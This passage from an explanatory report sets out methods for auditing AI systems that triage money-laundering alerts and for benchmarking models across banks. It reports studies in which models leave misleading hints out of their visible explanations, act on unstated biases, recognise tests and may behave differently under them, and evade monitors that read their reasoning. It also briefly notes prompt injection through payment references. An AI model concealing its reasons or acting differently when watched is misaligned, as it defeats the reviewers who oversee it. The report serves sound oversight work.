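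Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, extended this work to 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. These models write hidden reasoning before the answer that the user sees. Young gave them 498 questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. In 10,506 cases, the model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested. He then searched both texts for words related to the hint:

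| Where the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Hidden reasoning and visible answer | 32.4% |
| Hidden reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Visible answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The models mentioned the hint in their visible answers in about a third of cases. The share of cases in which they mentioned it only in their hidden reasoning ranged from 20% for one model to 95% for another. Where they mentioned the hint also depended on what kind it was. Models that followed a professor's opinion mentioned it in both the answer and the hidden reasoning 59% of the time, but when the hint was improperly obtained information, they mentioned it only in the hidden reasoning 63% of the time.

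These percentages are rough. Young counted every answer that matched the hint, and a model might have made some of those mistakes without it. Hidden reasoning is also much longer than an answer, so it is more likely to contain a keyword. In a companion study, *Lie to Me* (2026), two ways of scoring the models' reasoning rated 69.7% and 82.6% of it faithful. But some gaps are too large for the scoring to explain, such as that of one model that mentioned the hint in 93% of its hidden reasoning and in none of its answers. An examiner should therefore ask whether the supplier keeps the hidden reasoning, because the explanation in the file may be only the visible part.

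Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that an explanation can omit a hint without being false, since any account in words leaves something out. They had three small models explain the same answers many times. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned it rose to about 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. When the hint was in the formatting or metadata, more attempts made little difference. They also replaced the written reasoning with three dots. In many settings, this changed more than 20% of the answers whose reasoning had not mentioned the hint, which indicates that the reasoning had contributed to those answers.

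The objection is fair, but it doesn't help a reviewer who has only one explanation. If the owner's name affected the closure and the file doesn't mention it, she can't see the problem, whether the explanation is false or only incomplete. She could use the same method, though, because sixteen explanations of one closure may mention several factors that the first one omitted, and she can then test each of them.

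Newer models can do more work without writing anything down. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests advanced models before release, reported how hard a maths problem models could solve without written working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from at most 6 minutes for previously tested models, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimated 15 to 40 minutes on a broader set of tasks, with a plausible range of 8 minutes to an hour. The same group had earlier forecast that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028.

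Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write in AISI's technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than they expected. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) likewise predicts that written reasoning will become a poorer guide as models grow more capable.

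An investigator may well need less than 40 minutes to close a routine alert. The AISI figure is for maths problems, so it doesn't show that a model could judge an alert without written reasoning. But a reviewer can no longer assume that the model reached its judgment through the reasoning in the file.

Seeing an AI's full explanation can make a review worse. Exame describes a British test in which one OpenAI model checked records of another's actions in a simulated security task. The checking model missed 19% of violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full written reasoning. OpenAI did not publish the number of records or explain the result, and in other tests reading the reasoning helped. Still, this result is another reason for reviewers to look at the account records before they read the system's explanation.

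### Repeating the case

The simplest test is to resubmit the café alert several times without changing anything. Suppose the system closes it in 14 of 20 runs and escalates it in the other 6. The closure in the bank's log was then partly luck, and another café owner with an identical file might have faced an investigation.

Such a split sets a minimum for the error rate, as a disagreement between two reviewers does. If the alert has one right answer, the system was wrong in at least 30% of these runs. If a panel has judged either answer reasonable, the variation is not an error, but the bank still has to explain why it treats similar customers differently.

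A system that closes the same alert in all twenty runs could still escalate it up to about 14% of the time. The examiner would learn more about the system as a whole by running many alerts twice and counting how often the two decisions differ.

Repeats also show how much random variation to expect in the other tests. Without them, an examiner who changes the owner's name and gets a different decision can't tell whether the name caused the difference.

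### Rewording and reordering the file

Next, the examiner can change how the file presents the facts without changing the facts. She might reword the bank's note about the café, or put the customer's profile after the payments instead of before them. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that language models can be sensitive to details as small as spacing, capital letters and punctuation.

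The order in which options are listed can strongly affect an AI's choice. In an example from *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a small model had to choose from a list that included the cartoon series *Phineas and Ferb*. The model picked the series in all 30 responses when it was listed first, but in only 4 when it was listed last. The main cause of the choice was the show's position in the list, not its fame. A bank's system may be affected in a similar way if its instructions list the possible decisions in a fixed order.

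The test works only if the new version means the same thing as the original, an assumption Chen and colleagues state explicitly. An examiner can safely move a whole section of the file, but shuffling the dates of the deposits would change the evidence. She should also run each version several times. If the system closes the original in 18 of 20 runs and the reworded version in 16, the difference could easily be chance. If it closes the reworded version in only 11, the wording probably matters.

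### Changing the customer's name

A matched-pair test uses two versions of a case that differ in one fact. To see whether names affect the bank's system, the examiner could take 1,000 alerts and submit each one twice, once with a name typical of one ethnic group and once with a name typical of another. The names must not match anyone on a sanctions list, because a match would be a good reason for the system to react. She also has to change the name everywhere it appears, including in email addresses.

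Suppose the system makes the same decision on both versions in 960 of 1,000 pairs. In 30 of the others it escalates only the version with the first name, and in 10 only the version with the second. Chance alone should produce about as many differences in each direction, and it would produce a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 only about once in 450 tests. The first name therefore seems to raise the escalation rate by about 2 percentage points. Chance could easily produce a split of 22 to 18. Even with a split of 30 to 10, no single pair is strong evidence, because some of the 30 differences may be due to chance.

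Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, used this method on lending, hiring and university admissions. For lending, they gave seven models from 2025 up to 2,500 invented loan applications. A separate language model read a few applications and proposed factors that might affect decisions. Software then produced pairs of applications that differed in one factor. The researchers counted a factor as a hidden influence if it shifted approvals and the model cited it as a reason in no more than 30% of the pairs where the decision changed.

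The hidden influences found in lending decisions shifted approval rates by 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Five of the seven models favoured women. Two favoured applications written in a formal tone, by 3.3 and 4.4 points. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 points more often than those with a majority religion, although their applications differed only in one sentence about religion. When that sentence changed the decision, religion appeared in the model's stated reasons only 12.4% of the time.

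In one such pair, the model rejected the first application because the applicant's debts were too high for his income. It approved the second because that applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. A reviewer who saw only one of the files would have found a sensible reason for the decision and no mention of religion.

A factor can also appear in an explanation without having affected the decision. Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, often mentioned an applicant's likely background, sometimes to call it irrelevant to the loan.

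The study has limits that an examiner's tests would share. The applications were artificial, and the software that wrote the pairs sometimes changed more than one thing. A quality check removed 42% of the proposed factors for problems like this. For about a third of the influences across all three tasks, the range of plausible effects included zero. Arcuschin and colleagues also tested their method by secretly instructing a model to favour certain applicants, and found 34 of 40 planted biases. An examiner could check her tests the same way by asking for a deliberately faulty copy of the bank's system.

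Supervisors may permit a small difference between groups, which makes systems near the limit hard to judge. Pitsiorlas and colleagues let the auditor stop as soon as the evidence was clear, but their audits often ran out of queries without an answer when the true gap was close to the limit. Seeing the model's scores helped little in those cases. Suppose the limit is 5 points, the true effect of a name is 6, and the two decisions differ in 10% of pairs. By a rough calculation, the examiner would need about 3,900 pairs to show that the effect exceeds the limit. If the effect were 15 points and the decisions differed in 20% of pairs, about 70 pairs would be enough.

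Those audits compared different groups of applicants, so a gap could come from differences in their files as well as from the model. In a matched pair, the two files are identical except for the detail being tested.

### Changing the source of funds

A system that closed every alert would pass all the tests so far, because it would give the same answer whatever the wording or the customer's name. The examiner therefore also needs to change facts that should matter.

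In the café file, the owner's card sales and supplier payments fit his cash deposits. The examiner could replace the café's takings with cash from a stranger who has no connection to the business. Any competent investigator would find the changed version more suspicious. The examiner doesn't have to know the right decision on either version, as long as experts agree in advance which one should look more suspicious.

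She can learn more by changing the evidence in steps. Suppose she varies how much of the cash the café's till records explain, and runs each version 20 times on two systems:

| Share of cash explained | Escalations by system A | Escalations by system B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 1 | 0 |
| 50% | 8 | 0 |
| 25% | 17 | 1 |
| 0% | 20 | 2 |

System A responds to the till records but System B hardly does, so if System B's explanations cite them, something else is probably driving its decisions. The test doesn't show at what point a system should start escalating, so experts still have to judge that.

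*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* proposes building such checks into the system. The software changes the evidence, for instance by removing a link to a high-risk counterparty or altering the signs of structuring, and then checks whether the decision and the explanation change together. An explanation that still cites the link after its removal is wrong. The system scored 0.76 on the study's measure of this, where 1 is perfect, but the test used synthetic alerts.

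A system can fail this test even when its explanations look sound. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of medical AI, distinguishes whether the cited facts support the current answer from whether a realistic change to the case would justify a different one. A system may do well on one question and badly on the other. A case review mostly addresses the first, so reviewers need to test the system on altered files to answer the second.

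### Removing the fact that the rationale relies on

If the system's stated reason for closing the alert is that "card sales are consistent with a busy café", the examiner can remove the card sales and run the system again. For an escalation, she may have to add evidence instead. If the stated reason is that there are no supplier invoices, she can add some.

When an AI complains that a file lacks information, the reviewer should first check whether the complaint is true. Rastogi had small models choose between short profiles, then name one they had rejected and say what information it lacked. In about 32% of the specific complaints, the profile did contain that information. A reviewer can catch this kind of error by reading the file, without access to the system.

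Where the information really was missing, Rastogi added a sentence that supplied it and had the model choose again. As a control, he added an irrelevant sentence of similar length. In one group of three models, the missing fact changed the choice more often than the irrelevant sentence did, but in a second group of three there was no clear difference. Irrelevant sentences also affected choices, and in one run the effect was stronger when the sentence was added to the rejected profile than to one the model hadn't mentioned. An examiner who removes the card sales should therefore also try removing an unimportant line of the same length.

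If removing a stated reason doesn't change the decision, the rationale may still be honest. Perhaps the card sales and the owner's six-year history would each have been enough to justify the closure, so removing only one has no effect. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) notes this problem for any test that changes one factor at a time. The examiner can remove both together. A change in the decision can also mislead, because a busy café with no card sales looks odd. Replacing the card sales with a plausible but uninformative record may work better than leaving a gap.

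### Submitting constructed cases

To count errors directly, which none of the tests so far does, the examiner needs cases whose answers she has fixed in advance. She can submit the planted files used to measure the reviewers' errors, such as the one on the café that kept depositing cash while it was shut, and calculate the system's catch rate in the same way.

Constructed cases also let her score the explanations, since she knows which warning signs she put in. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* had language models explain why requests had been denied under exact rules, so the true reasons were known. Of the explanations that gave the applicant valid advice on how to reverse the decision, 23% still left out at least one reason. The models did worse when a denial had four or more reasons. If an alert has five warning signs, its explanation may well cover only some of them.

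The examiner should check a sample of any test's results by hand. Rastogi found that his software had misread many answers, and in 17.1% of those he could check, it had recorded the option the model had just rejected. Uncorrected, this mistake would have increased the number of significant findings from four to six.

### What the tests can miss

A system can be consistently wrong, just as reviewers can share a bias. If it treats every cash business as harmless, it will look excellent on tests that repeat cases, reword them or use matched pairs. Changing the source of funds might expose the fault. A constructed case might too, but only if someone thought to build one about a cash business.

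Constructed cases tend to be too easy for the system, just as planted files tend to be too easy for reviewers. Experts also build them around laundering methods they already know, so a system can get every case right and still miss new methods. It therefore makes sense to start from real files and change as little as possible. Even then, the catch rate applies only to the kinds of change the examiner made.

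The system may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, 凤凰网 reports. According to Exame, OpenAI found that six of its models expressed a suspicion of being tested in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the real coding sessions it analysed. Neither result comes from bank alerts, and a real alert with one altered line should be much harder to recognise as a test than an artificial scenario. The figures also exclude any suspicion that a model leaves out of its written reasoning.

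The examiner can make her test cases harder to recognise by sending them through the bank's normal software, mixed with real alerts, and by keeping them secret from the supplier. She then has to make sure that the bank doesn't report an invented customer to the authorities. She can also rerun 500 old alerts under test conditions. If the system closed 450 of them in March but closes only 400 in the test, something about the test has changed its behaviour, and she should find out what before relying on any other result.

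Failing such a test is usually stronger evidence than passing it, because a system may pass by luck, by recognising the test or by being wrong in the same way every time. If a system behaves better when it recognises a test, the faults it still shows are likely to be at least as common in ordinary use. A failure can have an innocent cause, such as a badly edited file or a system that is unusually cautious under test, so the examiner should repeat the test with a different edit. If the owner's name still affects the decision, the bank has a fault to explain, even if nobody ever learns who was laundering money. If no decision changes in 1,000 pairs, she can report that these names affect fewer than about 0.3% of decisions on alerts like these under test conditions, but not whether the decisions are right.

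## Comparing systems with their peers

A bank's AI system can give the same answer to the same case every time and still treat customers very differently from another bank's system. An examiner with access to both can see that their decisions differ without knowing the correct answers. Finding out which system is right, if either is, requires further investigation.

### Three designs

The easiest comparison uses overall rates, such as the share of alerts each bank's system closes. Banks already have these figures, and a supervisor can collect them from every bank at once.

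Comparing decisions on identical cases takes more work, because somebody has to find or build cases that every system can judge. But it reveals differences that are not visible in overall rates. Two systems that each close 9,000 of the same 10,000 alerts could disagree on as many as 2,000 of them, since the 1,000 that one escalates may all be ones the other closes.

In a horizontal review, one examination team asks several institutions the same questions. This suits matters that can't be measured as a rate, such as who may change an AI system's instructions and how a bank tests a new version. The European Central Bank (ECB) ran a light version in 2025. It sent 13 banks questions about AI, particularly in credit scoring and fraud detection, and held meetings of three to four hours. The ECB (2025) describes these meetings as exploratory, with no follow-up at individual banks. The FCA's 2021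 review of challenger banks had more serious consequences, leading to the restrictions on Starling.

US regulators have been pressing lenders on data access, governance and outside suppliers of AI, according to Reuters' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026). The lenders' answers are easier to compare if one team collects them all, because a strict team will be equally strict with every bank.

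### Case mix

Overall rates mislead when institutions receive different blends of easy and hard cases, known as their case mix. Suppose the invented bank and a second bank each handle 10,000 alerts a month, but the second has many more high-risk customers:

| Group | Closed by the first bank | Closed by the second bank |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk customers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 3,600 of 6,000 (60%) |
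| All other customers | 8,500 of 9,000 (94%) | 3,900 of 4,000 (98%) |
| Total | 9,000 of 10,000 (90%) | 7,500 of 10,000 (75%) |

The second bank closes a smaller share of its alerts overall but a larger share of both high-risk alerts and others. Its overall rate looks cautious only because most of its alerts concern high-risk customers, whose alerts both banks escalate more often. If the second bank had the first bank's customers but kept its own closure rates, it would close 600 high-risk alerts and 8,775 others, or about 94% of the total. An examiner who compared only the overall rates would have suspected the wrong bank of closing too many alerts.

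She can adjust only for differences that both banks record in the same way. If they define "high-risk" differently, the adjustment compares unlike groups. Their monitoring software may also differ. If one bank's software flags even minor oddities, that bank will receive more trivial alerts, and its AI system will be right to close more of them. Giving both systems identical cases avoids these problems.

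### How Europe benchmarks credit-risk models

The most developed benchmarking exercise of this kind compares the models European banks use to estimate credit risk. Banks must fund part of their lending with capital, which absorbs losses, and supervisors allow some banks to calculate how much they need with their own models. The main inputs are a borrower's probability of default within a year and the share of the loan the bank would then lose. Lower estimates usually reduce the capital a bank needs, so banks have a reason to be optimistic.

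Article 78 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2013/36/EU* (2013) requires banks that use their own models to calculate capital requirements to report the models' results for a common set of "benchmark portfolios" at least once a year and explain their methods. Supervisors must pay particular attention to large differences in capital for the same exposure, to systematic underestimation, and to unusually high or low diversity in the banks' approaches. If a bank diverges significantly from most of its peers, its supervisor must find out why. The supervisor is required to take corrective action only if the bank's approach clearly underestimates the capital it needs and differences in actual risk don't explain the gap.

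For portfolios with few defaults, such as loans to governments, banks and large companies, the templates list individual borrowers. Each bank that lends to a listed borrower reports its own estimates for that borrower, so the banks' estimates can be compared on nearly identical cases. Mortgages and loans to small businesses involve too many borrowers to list, so banks report figures for defined groups of loans. The European Commission updated the portfolios and templates in August 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EU amending ITS on benchmarking of internal models for 2026 benchmarking exercise* (2026).

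The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that runs the exercise, has proposed further changes in its *Draft Implementing Technical Standards amending Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/3117* (2026). Starting with the 2027 exercise, banks would add their own largest exposures to the list of named borrowers and translate their rating grades into a common scale. Bankenverband (2026), the association of German private banks, responded by asking for a delay until 2028 because many banks depend on outside software suppliers.

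Banks send their data to both their national supervisor and the EBA. The EBA calculates benchmark values from all the submissions, distributes them to the supervisors and publishes a report. The banks also learn how their estimates compare with other banks' estimates. Each supervisor then assesses its own banks. It has three months after the EBA circulates the report to share its conclusions with the EBA and the other supervisors concerned.

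Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/180* (2017), supervisors must treat an extreme value as an indication of a significant difference, though it does not necessarily mean that the bank's model is wrong. They investigate the deviation using the model's documentation, the bank's own validation reports and the records of on-site visits. If these don't settle the matter, they can send questionnaires, interview staff or visit again.

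For named borrowers, supervisors can trace a difference further. If a bank ranks ten companies in the same order as its peers but attaches a higher probability of default to every grade, the supervisor would look at how the bank turns grades into probabilities. If the bank ranks the companies in a different order, the cause is more likely to be the information it uses or the weight it gives to each fact. Supervisors also check whether collateral explains the gap, how often the bank updates its ratings and how far it relies on outside ratings. Reliance on outside ratings matters because if five banks all follow one rating agency, their agreement reflects only that agency's opinion.

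### Why the method matters most when defaults are rare

Suppose a bank lends to 100 large companies and estimates that each has a 0.1% chance of defaulting in any year. If that is correct and defaults are independent, the bank has a 61% chance of seeing no defaults in five years. If the true probability is three times as high, the chance is still 22%. Five years of results would therefore give the bank little evidence about whether its estimate is right.

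With 10,000 mortgages and an estimated annual default rate of 0.76%, the bank expects 76 defaults a year. If the true rate were three times as high, about 228 borrowers would default in the first year, and the bank would almost certainly notice the error.

A supervisor can compare a bank's estimates with its peers' without waiting for defaults. If seven banks put a company's probability of default near 0.1% and an eighth puts it at 0.03%, the supervisor can ask the eighth bank about the difference the same year. Closed money-laundering alerts are more like the large companies than the mortgages, because few launderers are confirmed and confirmation comes late.

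### What the June 2026 report found

The EBA's *Report on the 2025 Credit Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026) covers 99 banks and uses data from the end of 2024. Their average estimates differ widely, even within one type of lending. For banks that estimate all the main inputs themselves, the probabilities of default were:

| Type of borrower | 10th percentile of banks | Median | 90th percentile of banks |
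|---|---|---|---|
| Banks and similar institutions | 0.09% | 0.22% | 1.02% |
| Large companies | 0.38% | 0.83% | 2.42% |
| Other companies, excluding small and medium-sized ones | 0.94% | 1.73% | 2.65% |
| Residential mortgages | 0.37% | 0.76% | 1.40% |

These are averages over each bank's own borrowers, so differences between borrowers account for some of the spread. To see how much, the EBA sorted banks into four groups by their average default rate over ten years. Groups with higher default rates generally had higher estimates, but the groups overlapped heavily, and the EBA concluded that underlying risk did not seem to explain all of the spread. It plans to study other possible causes, such as differences in safety margins and in the length of historical data. For losses after default, the ratio of corporate loans to their collateral explained only 15% of the variation between banks.

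The spread has narrowed over time. Among 40 banks that reported corporate lending throughout the period, the range containing the middle 90% of average default estimates shrank from 3.5 percentage points in 2015 to 2.5 in 2025. The range containing the middle half stayed about the same, so the change came mostly from banks at the extremes. The EBA thinks this may be because regulators and supervisors have worked to harmonise methods. That is plausible, but banks' estimates can become more alike without becoming more accurate.

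Supervisors judged almost half of the estimates they assessed to be adequate. In several portfolios, they found about 10% to 13% unjustifiably low, but they rarely found more than 5% unjustifiably high. In 49% of the responses to an EBA question about how they had used the benchmarks, supervisors said they had not used them to identify new underestimates. In many cases, a programme to repair the models was already dealing with the problem. This makes it hard to say how many faults the exercise found that supervisors would otherwise have missed.

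### Different banks, same borrower

Studies of shared borrowers show how much banks' ratings differ when case mix has almost no effect. Large companies often borrow through syndicated loans, in which several banks each lend part of the money, so several banks rate the same company at the same time.

An early study, *Some Evidence on the Consistency of Banks' Internal Credit Ratings*, compared the ratings of more than two dozen lenders from 1994 to 1998, translated into a common ten-grade scale. Two lenders gave the same borrower effectively the same rating in about 45% of pairs. They came within two grades of each other in about 95%, though two grades is a large gap on that scale.

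Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, found that nine large US banks gave substantially different default estimates for the same loans. Only a few banks' estimates were systematically higher or lower than the rest. A supervisor who compared only the banks' average estimates would have missed much of the disagreement, because a bank's high estimates for some borrowers offset its low estimates for others.

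*Banking on Disagreement* (Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, 2026) used confidential data that large US banks report to the Federal Reserve. For the median loan, the highest and lowest estimates were 0.51 percentage points apart, a gap about 90% as large as the median estimate. The median loan had only three reporting banks, and this gap tends to grow with the number of banks.

The banks appear to interpret the same facts differently. Jin and colleagues estimated how strongly each bank's ratings responded to a borrower's profitability, debt and size. For transport companies, some banks weighted profitability about four times as heavily as others, and each bank's weights stayed fairly stable over time. Banks also seem to use private knowledge, since those with longer relationships gave their borrowers lower probabilities of default. Loans on which banks disagreed more were no more likely to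 default. Supervisors could therefore use disagreement to learn something about the banks' methods, but not to identify the riskier borrowers or which bank had rated them correctly.

### From numbers to written judgments

All of these comparisons concern numerical estimates, so an examiner can subtract one from another, such as 0.1% from 0.3%. Supervisors would have to change several parts of the exercise to benchmark written judgments, because the difference between "closed, consistent with café trade" and "escalated, cash pattern unexplained" can't be calculated that way.

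Comparing banks' AI systems would first require shared cases. A large company may borrow from eight banks, but a café owner usually has only one, so a supervisor would have to send the banks anonymised or invented files. Each file would have to contain everything a system could look up, or the comparison would partly reflect differences between the banks' databases. AI systems make this easier in one respect, because a bank can run 500 extra files through its software far more cheaply than it can have investigators read them.

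The systems would also need to answer in a common format, much as the EBA wants a common rating scale. Each answer might include a decision, a confidence score and the two or three facts that mattered most, chosen from a fixed list. The supervisor can count how often each system departs from the majority over several hundred files, since a yes-or-no decision on one file can't show how far a bank is from its peers. Experts would still have to read the explanations in a sample, because two systems can close the same alert for incompatible reasons.

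Banks would have to apply the same standard too. One bank may set its system to escalate at the first doubt, while another reserves escalation for stronger evidence, and both policies may be lawful. Supervisors could test every system under a common standard, but they would then learn less about its ordinary decisions. They would do better to keep each bank's own settings and treat policy as one possible explanation for a difference.

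Another difference is that the alert files would have to be kept secret. European banks know which borrowers are on the list, but they have to rate those borrowers anyway and hold capital based on the ratings. A bank that knew which alert files were coming could tune its system to them without any such consequence, so supervisors would need new files each year.

### Comparing an AI system with the process it replaces

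When a bank introduces an AI system, the most useful peer may be the staff who did the work before. Chen and colleagues designed MARIA for this situation. It assesses marginal risk, the risk of the new system minus the risk of the old process, and does not depend on either giving the right answers.

MARIA covers performance, security, fairness, privacy, cost and several other kinds of risk. Besides checking each system's consistency, evaluators can compare the new system's performance and efficiency with the old one's, or have the two compete in automatically scored games, such as a persuasion duel in which each side tries to change the other's beliefs. The new system ranks above the old only if it is no worse on any chosen measure and better on at least one. If it is faster but less fair, the evaluators report that they can't rank the two.

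In the framework's case study, two people at an organisation score each application from 1 to 5, and a third steps in if their weighted scores differ by more than a set amount, such as one point. The organisation considered replacing one of the two with a language model. Agreement between human and AI reviewers was moderate and generally lower than between two humans. The AI reviewer also changed how often the third person had to step in, and its scores showed a mild shift that may favour large vendors. Chen and colleagues report these results without numbers, so the case study is more useful as an illustration of the method than as a measure of its value.

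The case study assumes that the risk of the human process is tolerable. Chen and colleagues admit that people often accept an existing process because it has caused no major failure or because nothing better is available. Neither reason justifies trusting the staff who used to close a bank's alerts, since wrong closures rarely come to light. For example, an AI system that only matched Starling's controls in 2021 would not have been good enough.

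An examiner can test the assumption by setting an acceptable error rate and then reviewing a random sample of the staff's old decisions. If the old process fails, the AI system has to meet the absolute standard as well as beat its predecessor. An error rate that was acceptable for staff may not be acceptable after automation, because a system can repeat one mistake for every similar customer. The system may also be open to new attacks, such as a money launderer hiding instructions to the model in a payment reference.

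Finding out which process makes fewer mistakes takes less work than measuring either error rate. Suppose the staff and the AI system separately judge 10,000 alerts and disagree on 500. Wherever they agree, they are right or wrong together, so only the 500 disagreements affect the difference between their error rates. If a blind panel sides with the system on 300 and with the staff on 200, the system makes 100 fewer errors, an improvement of one percentage point. (The panel's own mistakes add some uncertainty.)

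But the panel has learned nothing about the other 9,500 alerts. If the system and the staff were both wrong on 100 of them, their error rates are 3% and 4%. If both were wrong on 2,000, the rates are 22% and 23%. The marginal risk is the same in both cases, but no supervisor should accept error rates of 22% and 23%.

### Agreement is not accuracy

It is tempting to assume that two systems are probably right whenever they agree. How safe that assumption is depends on whether they make their mistakes independently. Suppose each of two systems is wrong in 10% of yes-or-no cases. The table compares independent errors with errors that both systems make together in 8% of cases:

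| | Independent errors | Both wrong in 8% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81% | 88% |
| Both wrong | 1% | 8% |
| They disagree | 18% | 4% |
| Agreed answers that are wrong | 1.2% | 8.3% |

With independent errors, the systems agree on 82 of every 100 cases and are wrong in 1 of those 82, or about 1.2%. With shared errors, they agree on 96 and are wrong in 8 of those, or about 8.3%. An agreed answer is then only slightly more reliable than a single system's answer, which is wrong 10% of the time. An examiner who took high agreement as reassurance would be more confident when errors are shared, even though the agreed answers are wrong more often.

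The same problem arises when comparing an AI system with staff. If the bank trained the system on the staff's past decisions, the system may have learned their mistakes, and Chen and colleagues warn that agreement measures may then be invalid. A system that avoids those mistakes will look worse on these measures because it disagrees with the staff who share them.

### Shared errors among language models

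Banks that buy AI systems from different suppliers may still share errors, because the suppliers may build on similar language models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

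More recent tests also find that models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine AI judges were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total. If their errors had been independent, the expected number was less than one. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between those of human forecasters.

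Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimated what such panels are worth. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, their votes carry about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent votes. For ten small open-weight judges, *ρ* was 0.21 and the result was about 3.5. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were far more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. They made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. By a rough calculation, when two such models agree, they are wrong about 5% of the time, compared with less than 1% if their errors were independent.

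Adding weaker but different models to a panel makes it more independent, though not necessarily more accurate. A mixed panel of 11 models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority was right in 91.5% of cases, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models.

Some of this correlation may come from the questions, since two models with nothing in common will still tend to fail on the same hard cases. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, found that much of the apparent excess agreement disappeared, and some of it reversed, when they adjusted for each question's difficulty. But they inferred difficulty from the models' own answers, so a mistake that most models share can make a question look hard. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, those models hardly seemed correlated, but the correlation appeared as they added other models. Hossain and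 colleagues measured difficulty with a separate group of weaker models, and adjusting for it barely changed the correlation between the leading models on their main data set.

An examiner doesn't need to know why two systems make the same errors to judge how far to trust their agreed answers. If the systems are wrong together in 8% of cases, 8.3% of their agreed answers are wrong, whether the cases were hard or the systems were alike. She does need to know the cause when she decides what to do next, because a differently built system could help with errors that come from similar models but may do little for cases that are hard for everyone.

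Agreement between models can still be useful. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) uses it to select answers to reasoning problems and predicts that this works when the models' errors are not closely correlated. How often all the models fail together varies by subject. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all 17 models failed on about 5% of a set of maths problems, but each of 130 graduate-level science questions was answered correctly by at least one of 52 models. The study also shows that correlations between pairs of models aren't enough to determine how often the whole group fails. An examiner should therefore count joint failures directly by sending the same planted files to every bank's system.

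None of these tests used bank alerts, but hiring data show similar patterns in real decisions. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied 3 million job applicants screened by one vendor's algorithms. Among those who applied for ten positions, the algorithms recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than chance would predict. Some may have been weak candidates for every job. But if the algorithms made the same mistake about an applicant, comparing one employer's decision with another's would not have exposed it.

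### Outliers and imitation

Benchmarking can itself make errors more alike. A bank that knows its supervisor will question unusual results has a reason to move towards the average, even if its own estimate is better. Suppose one bank's system escalates far more cafés than other banks' systems do because it has detected a new laundering method. If the bank adjusts the system to escalate fewer cafés and avoid questions, its figures will look normal, but the launderers will be less likely to be caught.

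The directive addresses this danger by requiring that corrective action not standardise methods, create wrong incentives or "cause herd behaviour". Supervisors must also look at unusually low diversity as well as high. An outlier is therefore a reason to investigate, but doesn't by itself show that a model is wrong. In the EBA's parallel exercise on market risk (losses from changes in market prices), supervisors considered most deviations in banks' own models justified, according to the EBA's press release (2026).

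This reply deals with unfair verdicts, but banks still have an incentive to conform, because answering a supervisor's questions takes time even when the answers are good. A supervisor can reduce that incentive by also examining some banks chosen at random from the middle of the range. This would also give her a chance of finding a mistake that all the banks share, which a search for outliers could not reveal.

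## Using outcomes that arrive late or only for some cases

Defaults and convictions come from outside the case file, so they can expose a mistake that every bank shares. But they arrive months or years after the decision, and the decision often determines which outcomes anyone ever sees.

### The 200 refused applicants

Suppose a lender's AI system handles 1,000 loan applications, approves 800 and refuses 200. Of the 800 borrowers, 40 default, a rate of 5%. The lender's outcomes are selective because it never lent to the other 200 and so doesn't know whether they would have repaid. The default rate would be 5% whether all 200 would have defaulted or all would have repaid. With ten more years of such records, the lender would only learn more about people like those it already approves.

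The lender can estimate how many refused applicants would have defaulted by approving some of them at random. Say it draws 20 of the 200 by lottery and lends to them on its normal terms. If 6 default, the estimated default rate among the refused is 30%, or about 60 of the 200. With only 20 loans, the 95% interval runs from roughly 12% to 54%. Even 12% is well above 5%, so the system did pick out riskier applicants.

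That doesn't yet mean it was right to refuse them. Suppose the lender earns $1,000 on a loan that is repaid and loses $4,000 on a default. It breaks even at a default rate of 20%, which lies inside the interval. With 100 trial loans and 30 defaults, the interval would narrow to about 21% to 40%, just above the break-even rate. The lender would lose about $50,000 on the 100 trial loans, compared with about $10,000 on the 20.

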